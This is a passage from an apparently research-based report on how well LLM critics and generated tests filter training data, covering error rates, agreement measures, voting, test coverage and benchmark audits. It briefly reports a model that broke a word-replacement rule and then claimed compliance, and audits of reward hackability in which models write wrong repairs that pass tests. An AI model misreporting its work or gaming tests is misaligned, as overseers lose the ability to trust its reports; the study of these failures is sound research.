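OpenAI had similar problems with CriticGPT, a model it trained in 2024 to find errors in code. Recchia and colleagues describe how contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs to create its training examples. CriticGPT found errors in training data that people had rated flawless, which showed that critics could improve on human screening. But it also invented bugs, and a single critique did not help people in competitive programming.

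### Errors in written reasoning

Reasoning in prose is harder to check than code because there is usually nothing to run, and people may disagree about where an error is. Recchia and colleagues built five datasets to study this, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. Experts had marked the errors in the flawed solutions.

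In March 2025, the researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B as critics. Each critic first judged whether a solution was correct or flawed. For flawed solutions, a Claude model then compared the error the critic described with the one the expert had marked.

Critics that classified solutions about equally well sometimes differed widely in how well they identified errors. One dataset contains 191 difficult science questions with misleading solutions, most of which experts had rewritten to make the mistakes less obvious. GPT-4o classified these solutions about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini but was much worse at identifying the first error. On Lojban, all the models classified sentences similarly well, but o3-mini was clearly better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B at explaining what was wrong.

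A correct solution makes the error easier to find. For the science and mathematics questions, the researchers also gave a model both the correct and flawed solutions and asked it to identify the first error. Its answer matched the recorded error in 73.8% of the science cases and 92.6% of the mathematics cases. The critics, which saw only the flawed solution, missed some errors that a model could find with both. Most filters for newly written data also lack a correct solution to compare against, since a developer who had a trusted solution would have less need for a new one.

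Errors in an argument are especially hard to find when its conclusion is right. In part of the programming dataset, the critic reads an argument about whether a program works and has to explain any fault in it. Both models and human annotators often missed subtle mistakes in arguments that reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. A filter that checks only the final answer will keep solutions like these in the training data, and a critic added to catch the faulty reasoning will have to find the kind of error it is worst at finding.

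Some of these misses may be disagreements about what the error is. Human experts named the recorded error in 26.4% of arguments with the right verdict, compared with 59.6% of a wider set of arguments about programs. Clinicians matched the recorded error in 34.4% of the flawed medical answers. Low scores for naming errors are therefore hard to interpret without an expert's score for comparison.

The classification scores are also limited because they exclude many of the hardest cases. In the law, surgery and Lojban data, at least two experts reviewed each sentence, and in 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%) only one of them objected. Recchia and colleagues left these sentences out of the evaluation, which makes the labels more reliable, but a filter that screens real reasoning has to accept or reject disputed sentences too.

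### Finer scores and comparisons in 2026

Newer systems often ask a critic to pick the best of several attempts, without requiring it to call any of them correct. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that gets more information from the same critic by using the probabilities behind its scores.

A model that gives a mark from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each possible mark, and an ordinary critic reports only the most probable one. Kwok and colleagues take the average instead:

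score = Σ (probability of mark v) × v

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the ordinary score is 4 and the average is 4.4. For another attempt with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary score is also 4 but the average is 4.1, so the averages separate two attempts that would otherwise tie. The method uses a 20-point scale and averages the results over repeated runs and three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

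The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic on tasks from Terminal-Bench V2, in which a model works through a computer's command line. The critic compared pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed, so guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. Using the probabilities of 20 marks instead of only the most probable mark raised the share ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%, and combining the three criteria gave 78.3%. Additional runs helped less and less because the critic tended to make the same mistakes on difficult pairs.

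Ranking pairs is easier than filtering, because the critic only has to prefer one of two attempts at the same task. As a rough calculation, suppose that the scores of successful and failed attempts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the scores in a pair are independent. If the successful attempt scores higher in 77.5% of pairs, a filter with its cut-off halfway between the two averages would misjudge about 30% of the attempts of each kind, which gives an odds multiplier of about 2.3. A real filter would probably do worse, because it would have to use one cut-off for tasks of different difficulty.

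Finer scores don't remove the critic's uncertainty. In one task, an agent had to make a slow database query run faster without changing its result. The agent succeeded in one attempt, where it compared the old and new results on the real database, and failed in another, where it never did. Over 100 evaluations, the ordinary critic with a 5-point scale scored the successful attempt higher 12 times, tied the two 88 times and never scored the failed one higher. With averaged scores on the 20-point scale, it scored the successful attempt higher 77 times and the failed one higher 23 times. The finer scores help a developer who must choose one attempt, but a developer who can discard uncertain cases might prefer the ties.

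The method did improve the results of much stronger models. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among them. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the chosen attempt 86.5%. A perfect critic would have reached 92.1%, so the critic achieved 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, it chose among attempts by three different models and raised success from 76.1% to 78.2%, which was 25% of the possible gain.

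These results qualify the older finding that weaker models are of little use as critics. Crupi and colleagues found that small models could barely tell correct functions from wrong ones, but in Kwok and colleagues' work, Gemini 2.5 Flash could select useful work by a newer and more capable model. Kwok and colleagues do not report how often Gemini would accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one on its own, so their work does not confirm or overturn the false rejection rates Jin and Chen measured.

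Claude 4.5 Sonnet is the most recent critic for which these studies report both error rates on ordinary programs, and its strictness may not carry over to newer models or other material. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was more likely to accept a flawed formal specification than to reject a sound one, the opposite of what Jin and Chen found.

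## Whether a critic agrees with itself and with other critics

The error rates in the previous sections mostly come from one verdict per item. If a critic's verdict changes from run to run, part of its error is random, and further runs can reduce it. Further runs don't help with a mistake the critic makes every time, and a second critic helps only if it doesn't make that mistake too. A developer therefore needs to know whether a critic repeats its verdicts, whether other critics reach the same ones, and whether the verdicts are right when all the critics agree. Papers on training data often report agreement between critics without checking whether the agreed verdicts are right.

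### Agreement beyond chance

Two critics that both accept most items will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the critics agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each accepted items at random at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two critics judge 100 items. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the items. Each critic also accepts 80% of the items, so they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each critic accepted only half of the items, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

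Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all items get the same verdict. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply similar corrections to more than two sets of verdicts, which can come from different critics or from repeated runs of one critic. None of these measures uses the correct answer, so critics can score 1 and be wrong about every item.

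### What voting can and can't remove

A filter can run a critic n times and reject the item if at least r runs object, as AlphaVerus does with 32 samples. If each run objects independently with probability q, the chance of rejection is

P(Binomial(n, q) ≥ r) = Σ C(n, k) q^k (1 − q)^(n − k), summed from k = r to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The table applies this to five runs of a hypothetical critic that objects to flawed items with probability 0.6 and to sound ones with probability 0.2. The last column gives the odds multiplier, (1 − a)/b.

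| Rule | Flawed items rejected | Sound items rejected | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run only | 60% | 20% | 2.0 |
| At least 1 of 5 objects | 99% | 67% | 32 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 91% | 26% | 8.5 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 68% | 6% | 3.0 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| All 5 object | 8% | 0.03% | 1.1 |

A majority vote over three runs (r = 3) keeps fewer flawed items and discards fewer sound ones than a single run. Rejecting an item if any run objects to it gives much purer data but discards two-thirds of the sound items. With enough runs, a majority vote would remove almost all the flawed items and keep almost all the sound ones.

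That result depends on the critic having the same chance of catching every flawed item. Suppose instead that it always objects to the same 60% of flawed items and the same 20% of sound ones, and never objects to the rest. All five runs then give the same verdict on any item, so every voting rule in the table rejects 60% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones, just as a single run does.

As the number of runs grows, a majority vote approaches whichever verdict the critic gives more often, right or wrong. Voting therefore reduces random error but can make a frequent mistake more likely. For example, if a critic objects to a particular flawed item in 30% of runs, a majority vote over five runs has only a 16% chance of catching it.

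### How often critics repeat their verdicts

In October 2025, Haldar and Hockenmaier reported how well three models judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Each model judged every summary three times with the same prompt and settings. The table shows agreement among the three runs (Krippendorff's alpha) and balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. The values in the column for independent errors are calculated by assuming that mistakes are random and equally common for both kinds of summary.

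| Critic | Alpha | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

Voting improved every model, but by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Qwen3-32B gained 1.2 points but could have gained 9.6 if its errors had been independent, so it must have repeated most of its mistakes from run to run.

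A developer can make verdicts more repeatable by turning off sampling, so that the model always chooses its most probable next word. The critic then repeats its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning off sampling lowered accuracy slightly, to 79.2% for Qwen3-32B and 58.4% for Llama 3.1.

Repeatability also depends on the task. When the same models compared chatbot conversations, Qwen3-32B was again the most repeatable, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

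A critic's verdicts can be much less stable on some questions than on others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the critic's most common verdict on that question, but for the median question the figure was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict every time on 10 questions, while on one question 56% of its runs differed from its most common verdict, which was possible because it could also call a tie.

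These rates may be higher than a typical filter would show. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and varied the order in which the critic saw them, so some reversals may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. That preference can't affect a filter that judges one item at a time.

Yagubyan calculates that the majority verdict from 11 runs would match the majority verdict from all 50 with 95% probability on average, and that the least stable questions need 15 runs. These figures are useful for choosing how many runs to use for a stable verdict, but the critic's most common verdict may still be wrong.

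A more repeatable critic can be less accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small models that rated each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3%, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its ratings agreed less with human ratings. The difference in agreement was largest in mathematics, where the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B.

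Stable averages are even weaker evidence, because changes on individual items can cancel out. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were at most 0.021 wide, which is precise enough to separate good models from poor ones. But a data filter acts on each item separately, so the developer needs to know how often individual verdicts change.

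### What agreement between critics establishes

*Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tasks for models working through the command line. A critic scores each task specification from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the task can be solved without outside resources. The system keeps only specifications that score at least 4 on all five. In May 2026, the researchers tested this kind of scoring by having Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1, GLM-5 and Doubao 2.0 Pro each score the same 500 specifications.

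The four critics largely agreed about which specifications were better, with an intraclass correlation of 0.770 overall and between 0.708 and 0.812 for the separate criteria. This correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the specifications. The rest comes from differences between the critics and from noise.

But the study does not report agreement on whether to keep or reject a specification, which is the decision the filter needs. Scores of 3 and 4 lead to opposite results, and many scores were probably close to that cut-off, since the average for guideline quality ranged from 3.65 with GLM-5 to 4.05 with Gemini 3 Flash. A specification must also pass on all five criteria, so a one-point disagreement on any of them can change the outcome.

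The study may not have tested the critic that did the filtering either. The paper's list of costs gives DeepSeek-V3.2 as the only model for the stage that writes and filters the tasks, which was not one of the four models tested. Three people also scored 200 of the specifications, averaging 4.14 compared with 4.18 from the models. The averages could be this close even if the people and the models preferred different specifications.

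In another experiment, the same four critics mostly agreed with one another but often disagreed with the tests. Cheng and colleagues selected 300 recorded attempts that the system's tests had marked as failures, and gave each critic the instructions and complete record for each one. By majority vote, the critics judged that 67.7% of these attempts had completed the task. Fleiss' kappa was 0.742, so two critics agreed on about 89% of the attempts on average.

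The researchers conclude that many of these attempts were almost entirely correct and had failed over narrow details. That may be true, but the critics could also have all made the same mistake. All four read the same records, which can include false claims of success. In one example from the paper's error analysis, a model was allowed to replace words only with synonyms from a list, but it used other words and then reported that it had followed the rule. Critics that tended to accept such reports would agree with one another and be wrong. The paper reports no human review of the 300 attempts, so the critics' agreement doesn't show whether they or the tests were right.

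In *From Procedures to Permissions*, GPT-6 Sol judged 100 random trajectories (records of a model's attempts), drawn before filtering, with the same information and criteria as GLM-5.2, the critic used for the filter. The two models agreed on the overall decision for 91% of them. The paper gives no kappa, but GLM-5.2 kept 65% of the full set. If both critics kept 65% of the sample, chance agreement would be about 55% and kappa about 0.80. With only 100 trajectories, the true agreement could plausibly be from 84% to 95%, or a kappa between about 0.65 and 0.89 on the same assumption.

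This result supports the paper's claim that replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol would not change the filter's decisions much, but it is only weak evidence of accuracy. When two critics disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so nine disagreements mean at least nine errors between them, or an average error rate of at least 4.5%. The average could be much higher, because both critics could be wrong about any of the 91 trajectories they agreed on. Human labels for the same 100 trajectories could have been used to estimate each critic's error rate.

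A study that collects human labels may not use them to test the critic. *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to filter programming questions, first for relevance and then for whether the accepted answer contained a usable solution. To calibrate each filter, two of the researchers independently labelled 385 random questions. As the paper describes it, the reported kappas of 0.93 for the relevance filter and 0.71 for the answer filter measure agreement between these two people. This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but showing that the critic can would require comparing its verdicts with their labels.

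### Shared errors

Several critics provide less evidence than their number suggests if they tend to be wrong about the same items. Researchers express this as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of critics and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the critics' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and every vote counts in full. If all the critics make the same errors, ρ is 1 and together they count as one.

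*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine critics, so together they counted as only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the critics saw contradictions that weren't there, which suggests a common tendency that adding more critics of the same kind would not correct.

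The formula also shows that adding critics has a limited benefit, because n_eff approaches 1/ρ as n grows. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, combined 21 critic configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36. They counted as about 2.6 independent votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would count as only 2.8. The group still performed better than any single critic in it.

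Choosing critics from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 for critics from the same family and 0.34 for critics from different ones. The next table shows how such correlations could affect a filter that keeps an item only if two critics both accept it, assuming each critic accepts 10% of flawed items. If each critic's false acceptance rate is b and their correlation is ρ, the share of flawed items that both accept is b² + ρb(1 − b).

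| Relationship between the critics' errors | ρ | Flawed items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families, as in *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Same family, as in *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Identical | 1 | 10% |

A second critic from a different model family still removes 59% of the flawed items that the first one accepts, while one from the same family removes 42%. But assuming that the two critics err independently would underestimate the number of remaining flaws by a factor of four or more. *SynthAVE* measured its correlations over all items, and the correlations for flawed items alone could differ.

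*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less benefit from variety. Its ten critics counted as 3.51 votes on the main dataset, and the researchers could not explain the shared errors by model family, prompt style or training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) alone. On one dataset, critics from the same family had more strongly correlated errors, but the ten still counted as only 3.36 votes. Even two Qwen critics that differed only in training seed had error correlations of just 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore removes some shared errors, but many remain, perhaps because some items mislead most models.

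Even when all ten critics accept an item, their agreement provides only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent votes.

### Critics that judge text like their own

A critic can also share errors with the model that wrote the data. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text from closely related models, too highly. In a data filter, it would increase false acceptance of the mistakes that the writing model tends to make.

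The usual precaution against self-preference is to use a critic from a different model family. Gong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn the filtered questions into programming tasks with tests, then had GPT-5.4 score the tasks, citing earlier work on self-preference. Filtering by those scores kept 2,301 of 4,360 candidates. The researchers did not also score the tasks with a Claude model, so their results don't show whether using a different family changed which tasks were kept.

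Self-preference may be small for some kinds of data, as Crupi and colleagues found for code. *From Procedures to Permissions*, in which GLM-5.2 both produced and judged the trajectories, also provides indirect evidence. If GLM-5.2 had been much more lenient than GPT-6 Sol towards its own work, the two would have disagreed often, but they disagreed on only 9 of the 100 trajectories. The paper does not report which critic was more lenient in those nine cases. The comparison also cannot reveal mistakes in GLM-5.2's work that both critics overlooked.

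### Requiring one, two or three critics to agree

In *Learning What to Fail On* (results from August 2026), Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues tested how the number of critics affects a filter for generated training data. They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. Llama 4 Scout wrote new sentences to fit a given label, and the researchers selected those that RoBERTa-base, a small classifier, misclassified. They then kept an example only if every critic agreed with the intended label.

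| Critics that had to agree | Examples kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 16,147 | 91.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B | 9,312 | 91.49% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4 | 6,438 | 92.13% |

The last column seems to show how well the classifier performed after training on each filtered set, and almost certainly not the share of kept examples with correct labels. Kazoom and colleagues describe it both as "downstream accuracy" and as accuracy on the items that remain after filtering. However, the column's 92.13% is also the paper's figure for RoBERTa-base on the SNLI test set after retraining on examples that all three critics had accepted. Nobody checked the kept labels by hand, so the share that are correct is unknown.

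The critics often disagreed. Qwen3-32B rejected 42% of the examples that Gemma 3 had accepted, and Phi-4 rejected 31% of those that remained. Some of these rejections were probably correct. When Llama 4 Scout wrote a sentence that did not fit its intended label, RoBERTa-base could appear wrong for giving the right answer, so selecting its apparent mistakes would increase the share of bad labels. But without human labels, there is no way to tell how many sound examples the additional critics removed.

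The accuracy figures are only weak evidence for using three critics. In the closest comparisons, the retrained classifier reached 91.55% to 91.68% without any critics, which is higher than with one or two critics and about half a percentage point lower than with three. The paper reports a single result for each setting and no measure of variation across repeated training runs, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

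Kazoom and colleagues also tried three much smaller critics: SmolLM2-360M, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 89.74% with one critic to 90.96% when all three had to agree. But that was slightly below the result with Gemma 3 alone and below the results without any critics.

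## Where tests succeed and fail, and what critics add to them

### What a test result establishes

Critics can agree and still be wrong, but running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on a critic's opinion. If a test has a valid input and the correct expected output, any program that fails it is faulty. Passing shows only that the program was right on the inputs someone chose to try.

In the binary-search task from earlier sections, a program must print the leftmost position of k in a sorted list. A faulty program might print whichever copy of k it finds first. It will pass every test on lists without repeated numbers, because k has only one position in those lists. A single test with the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20 can expose the fault.

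*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) sets two requirements for a useful set of tests. The reference solution must pass the tests, and plausible wrong programs must fail them. Tests that don't meet the second requirement have low coverage, which raises the false acceptance rate. But tests that meet both requirements can still be too strict and reject correct programs that differ from the reference solution.

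### Low coverage

The MBPP benchmark has an average of 3.1 tests per task, and its extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on MBPP tasks and examined 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. An audit confirmed that the program was wrong in about 48% of these cases. Some of the other failures came from problems with the additional tests, so a larger test set isn't necessarily more accurate.

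Weak tests accept the same wrong program every time, so running them again doesn't help.

Developers sometimes measure coverage by the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *MIST-RL* (2026) warns that this share can be high even when plausible but wrong code passes. For example, a program that multiplies two numbers instead of adding them passes a test with the inputs 2 and 2, even though the test runs every line.

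Larger software tasks have the same problem. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks for training. In one task from the data-analysis library pandas, a model's repair passed every test but ignored a setting called `into`.

The researchers collected 1,854 distinct repairs that passed the tests for tasks they had already audited. They confirmed that 26.1% were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both judged 36.6% correct, and the other 37.3% remained undetermined. If these verdicts are right, between 37% and 74% of the passing repairs were correct.

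How many gaps in test coverage an audit finds also depends on which model looks for them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write wrong repairs that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A repair counted as wrong if it behaved differently from the reference repair on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8% over three runs. On 21.8% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5's repair differed from the reference on an input that the task description mentions.

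### Excessive strictness

Tests are too strict when they require something that the task description does not. In a SWE-Gym task from the data-management tool DVC, the tests rely on a private method and a private flag that are not in the description. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it organised its code differently.

The usual mechanical check on software-repair tasks can't detect tests that are too strict, because it runs the tests only on the old code and the reference repair. The tests and the reference repair come from the same code change, so the repair has the names and other details that the tests require.

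Zhang and colleagues judged the tests for 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found them too strict in 1,091 (55%). In about half of these, the tests required behaviour that the task description didn't ask for. Requirements for unspecified interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

Overly strict tests can make a task look difficult. In a sample of the original tasks, the researchers found such tests in 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts, but in only 20% of those it sometimes solved. After the researchers added a sentence stating the missing requirement to the description of one unsolved task from the moto library, the model solved it in seven of eight attempts.

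### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

Human screening doesn't remove all these faults. Three experts had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose these from the full 500 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

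In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the solution that the description didn't state. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it doesn't have a function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

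The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed. That selection also made low coverage hard to find, because a task looks solved and does not enter the audit if weak tests let wrong solutions pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but audited it in July 2026 and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company reviewed the 731 public tasks.

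1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes resolves an apparent ambiguity in the description. A researcher reviewed their findings and made the final judgement, calling 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark).
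3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They first formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution, and only then looked at the filter's analysis. They called 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark).

Engineers confirmed 87% of the filter's flags, and the researcher working with agents confirmed 70%. But people reviewed only the flagged tasks, so it is unknown how many of the other 445 are broken. If 10% of those were, the engineers' total would rise from 249 broken tasks to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken does not account for any that the filter missed.

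Later repairs suggest that OpenAI's filter did miss some broken tasks. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks for the second version, which took engineers 404 hours. The filter hadn't flagged at least 194 of those 480 tasks, though some of them may have needed only minor changes and not been broken.

The filter may have been more likely to miss low coverage than overly strict tests, because a wrong solution that passes leaves no sign of a problem, while a correct solution that fails leaves an error message to investigate. Even among the flagged tasks, the engineers chose low coverage as the main problem more often than the agents did (9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1%).

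A high score doesn't show that the tasks are sound either. OpenAI reports that the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers' count leaves at most 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken.

### Tests written by a model

If a task has no tests, a critic can write some, but it must choose the inputs and work out the correct output for each. *HarnessLLM* (2025) notes that models often get these outputs wrong, especially when the code is complex.

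*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by taking the outputs from programs that people wrote. Its HardTests collection covers 26,600 programming-competition problems. GPT-4o writes the inputs and a program that checks whether each input follows the problem's rules. The researchers then run up to eight human solutions and keep the tests if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

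GPT-4o directly writes ten small inputs per problem. It also writes programs that generate larger inputs, including some designed to defeat particular wrong solutions. The table shows precision, meaning the purity of the programs that pass, for the small inputs alone and for the full set.

| Programs written by | Tests | Easiest problems | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
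| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Small inputs only | 88.3% | 44.4% | 29.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Full HardTests | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | Small inputs only | 99.0% | 94.4% | 82.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | Full HardTests | 99.2% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 82.4% |

Precision falls on harder problems partly because fewer of the programs are correct to begin with. The two sets of tests can still be compared at the same difficulty level, because they are run on the same programs. On the hardest problems, 95% of Qwen's correct programs passed each set. But with small inputs alone, about 11.5 wrong programs passed for every correct one, compared with 0.8 for the full set, so the better inputs cut the number of wrong programs that passed by a factor of almost 15.

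One of the paper's examples shows why small or random test inputs are not enough. A program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a simple solution follows each path separately. This is usually fast on random trees because they are shallow. But if the tree is a single chain of 100,000 nodes, the program needs about 5 billion steps and may exceed the time limit. Tests will expose this problem only if whoever writes them thinks to include a long chain.

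*Themis*, a system that Ye, Liu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, also has models write input generators and takes the outputs from existing solutions. With the best model, it produced enough tests for 95% of the problems, and these tests caught 93% of wrong programs. However, the researchers generated the wrong programs by prompting models to imitate programmers of different skill levels. Tests may catch fewer of the mistakes that a model makes when trying to solve the problem.

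Models do worse when they have to write an input that exposes a fault. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), Qwen3-32B scored 43.8% overall and GPT-4.1 36.5%. Qwen3-32B scored 52.2% on programs that gave wrong answers but 21.2% on those that were too slow. Human experts did substantially better than any of the models, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

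Generated tests can also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that, for some problems, generated tests caught wrong solutions but also failed correct ones, because some inputs were outside the specification. The researchers remove the worst tests first and discard the whole problem if they would have to remove too many. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) instead gives programs partial credit for the share of tests they pass, so that one bad test doesn't cancel the whole reward.

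A more basic problem arises when one model writes both the solution and the tests, because passing then shows only that both follow the same interpretation of the task, which may be wrong. Suppose a model mistakenly counts positions from one instead of zero in the binary-search task. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, its program prints 2, and its test gives 2 as the correct output. The wrong program passes, while a correct program, which prints 1, fails.

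He and colleagues briefly discuss a partial remedy, which is to have a model write a slow but simple solution to supply the outputs. This can reveal an error in a complicated algorithm, but it won't correct a misreading of the task. Asking a model to check its own work may not help much either. Zhang found that two leading models were poor at recognising which of their own programs were wrong when those programs had passed weak tests.

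A developer with one trusted solution can at least remove the tests it fails. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong repairs, the reference repair failed 61.9% of the tests. Without that repair, a developer could have kept these tests and rejected correct repairs.

### Running the critic's repair

A critic that rejects a program can also propose a repaired version. Jin and Chen use these repairs to check rejections, because the critics in their study often rejected correct programs. Their fix-guided filter runs the original program and the repair on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description, then does one of four things.

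1. If both programs pass and give the same outputs on the additional inputs, the filter accepts the original, because the repair was unnecessary.
2. If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and asks the critic to judge again, showing it the tests that failed. The rejection stands if two such rounds don't settle the matter.
3. If the original passes and the repair fails, the filter accepts the original, because the critic's change introduced a fault.
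4. If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.

For example, a critic might claim that a correct binary search stops one step too early and change its stopping condition. If the changed program runs forever when k is absent, it fails and the filter accepts the original.

The next table gives the error rates on MBPP before and after filtering, using Jin and Chen's full prompt.

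| Critic | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | False rejection before | False rejection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.4% | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.1% | 10.2% | 30.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.3% | 5.6% | 61.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 1.7% | 90.8% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 43.5% |

The filter greatly reduced false rejection and barely changed false acceptance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's odds multiplier rose from 7.3 to 13. Average false rejection also fell on the other two benchmarks, from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. On QuixBugs, false acceptance rose by 2.5 percentage points for four of the five critics, meaning each accepted one more buggy program. Jin and Chen attribute this to the benchmark's limited tests.

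These results don't show how well the method would work without existing tests. The correct programs in the study are the benchmarks' reference solutions, which should pass the benchmarks' own tests, so a developer running only those tests would have rejected almost none of them. With the critic and the filter, GPT-4o rejected 40% of them on MBPP. Some of these rejections may have come from the additional tests, since a correct program fails any test whose expected output is wrong.

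Jin and Chen do not report results with the generated tests alone, which are all that a developer without other tests could use. The filter runs only when the critic rejects a program and offers a repair, so it can't catch a buggy program that the critic accepts.

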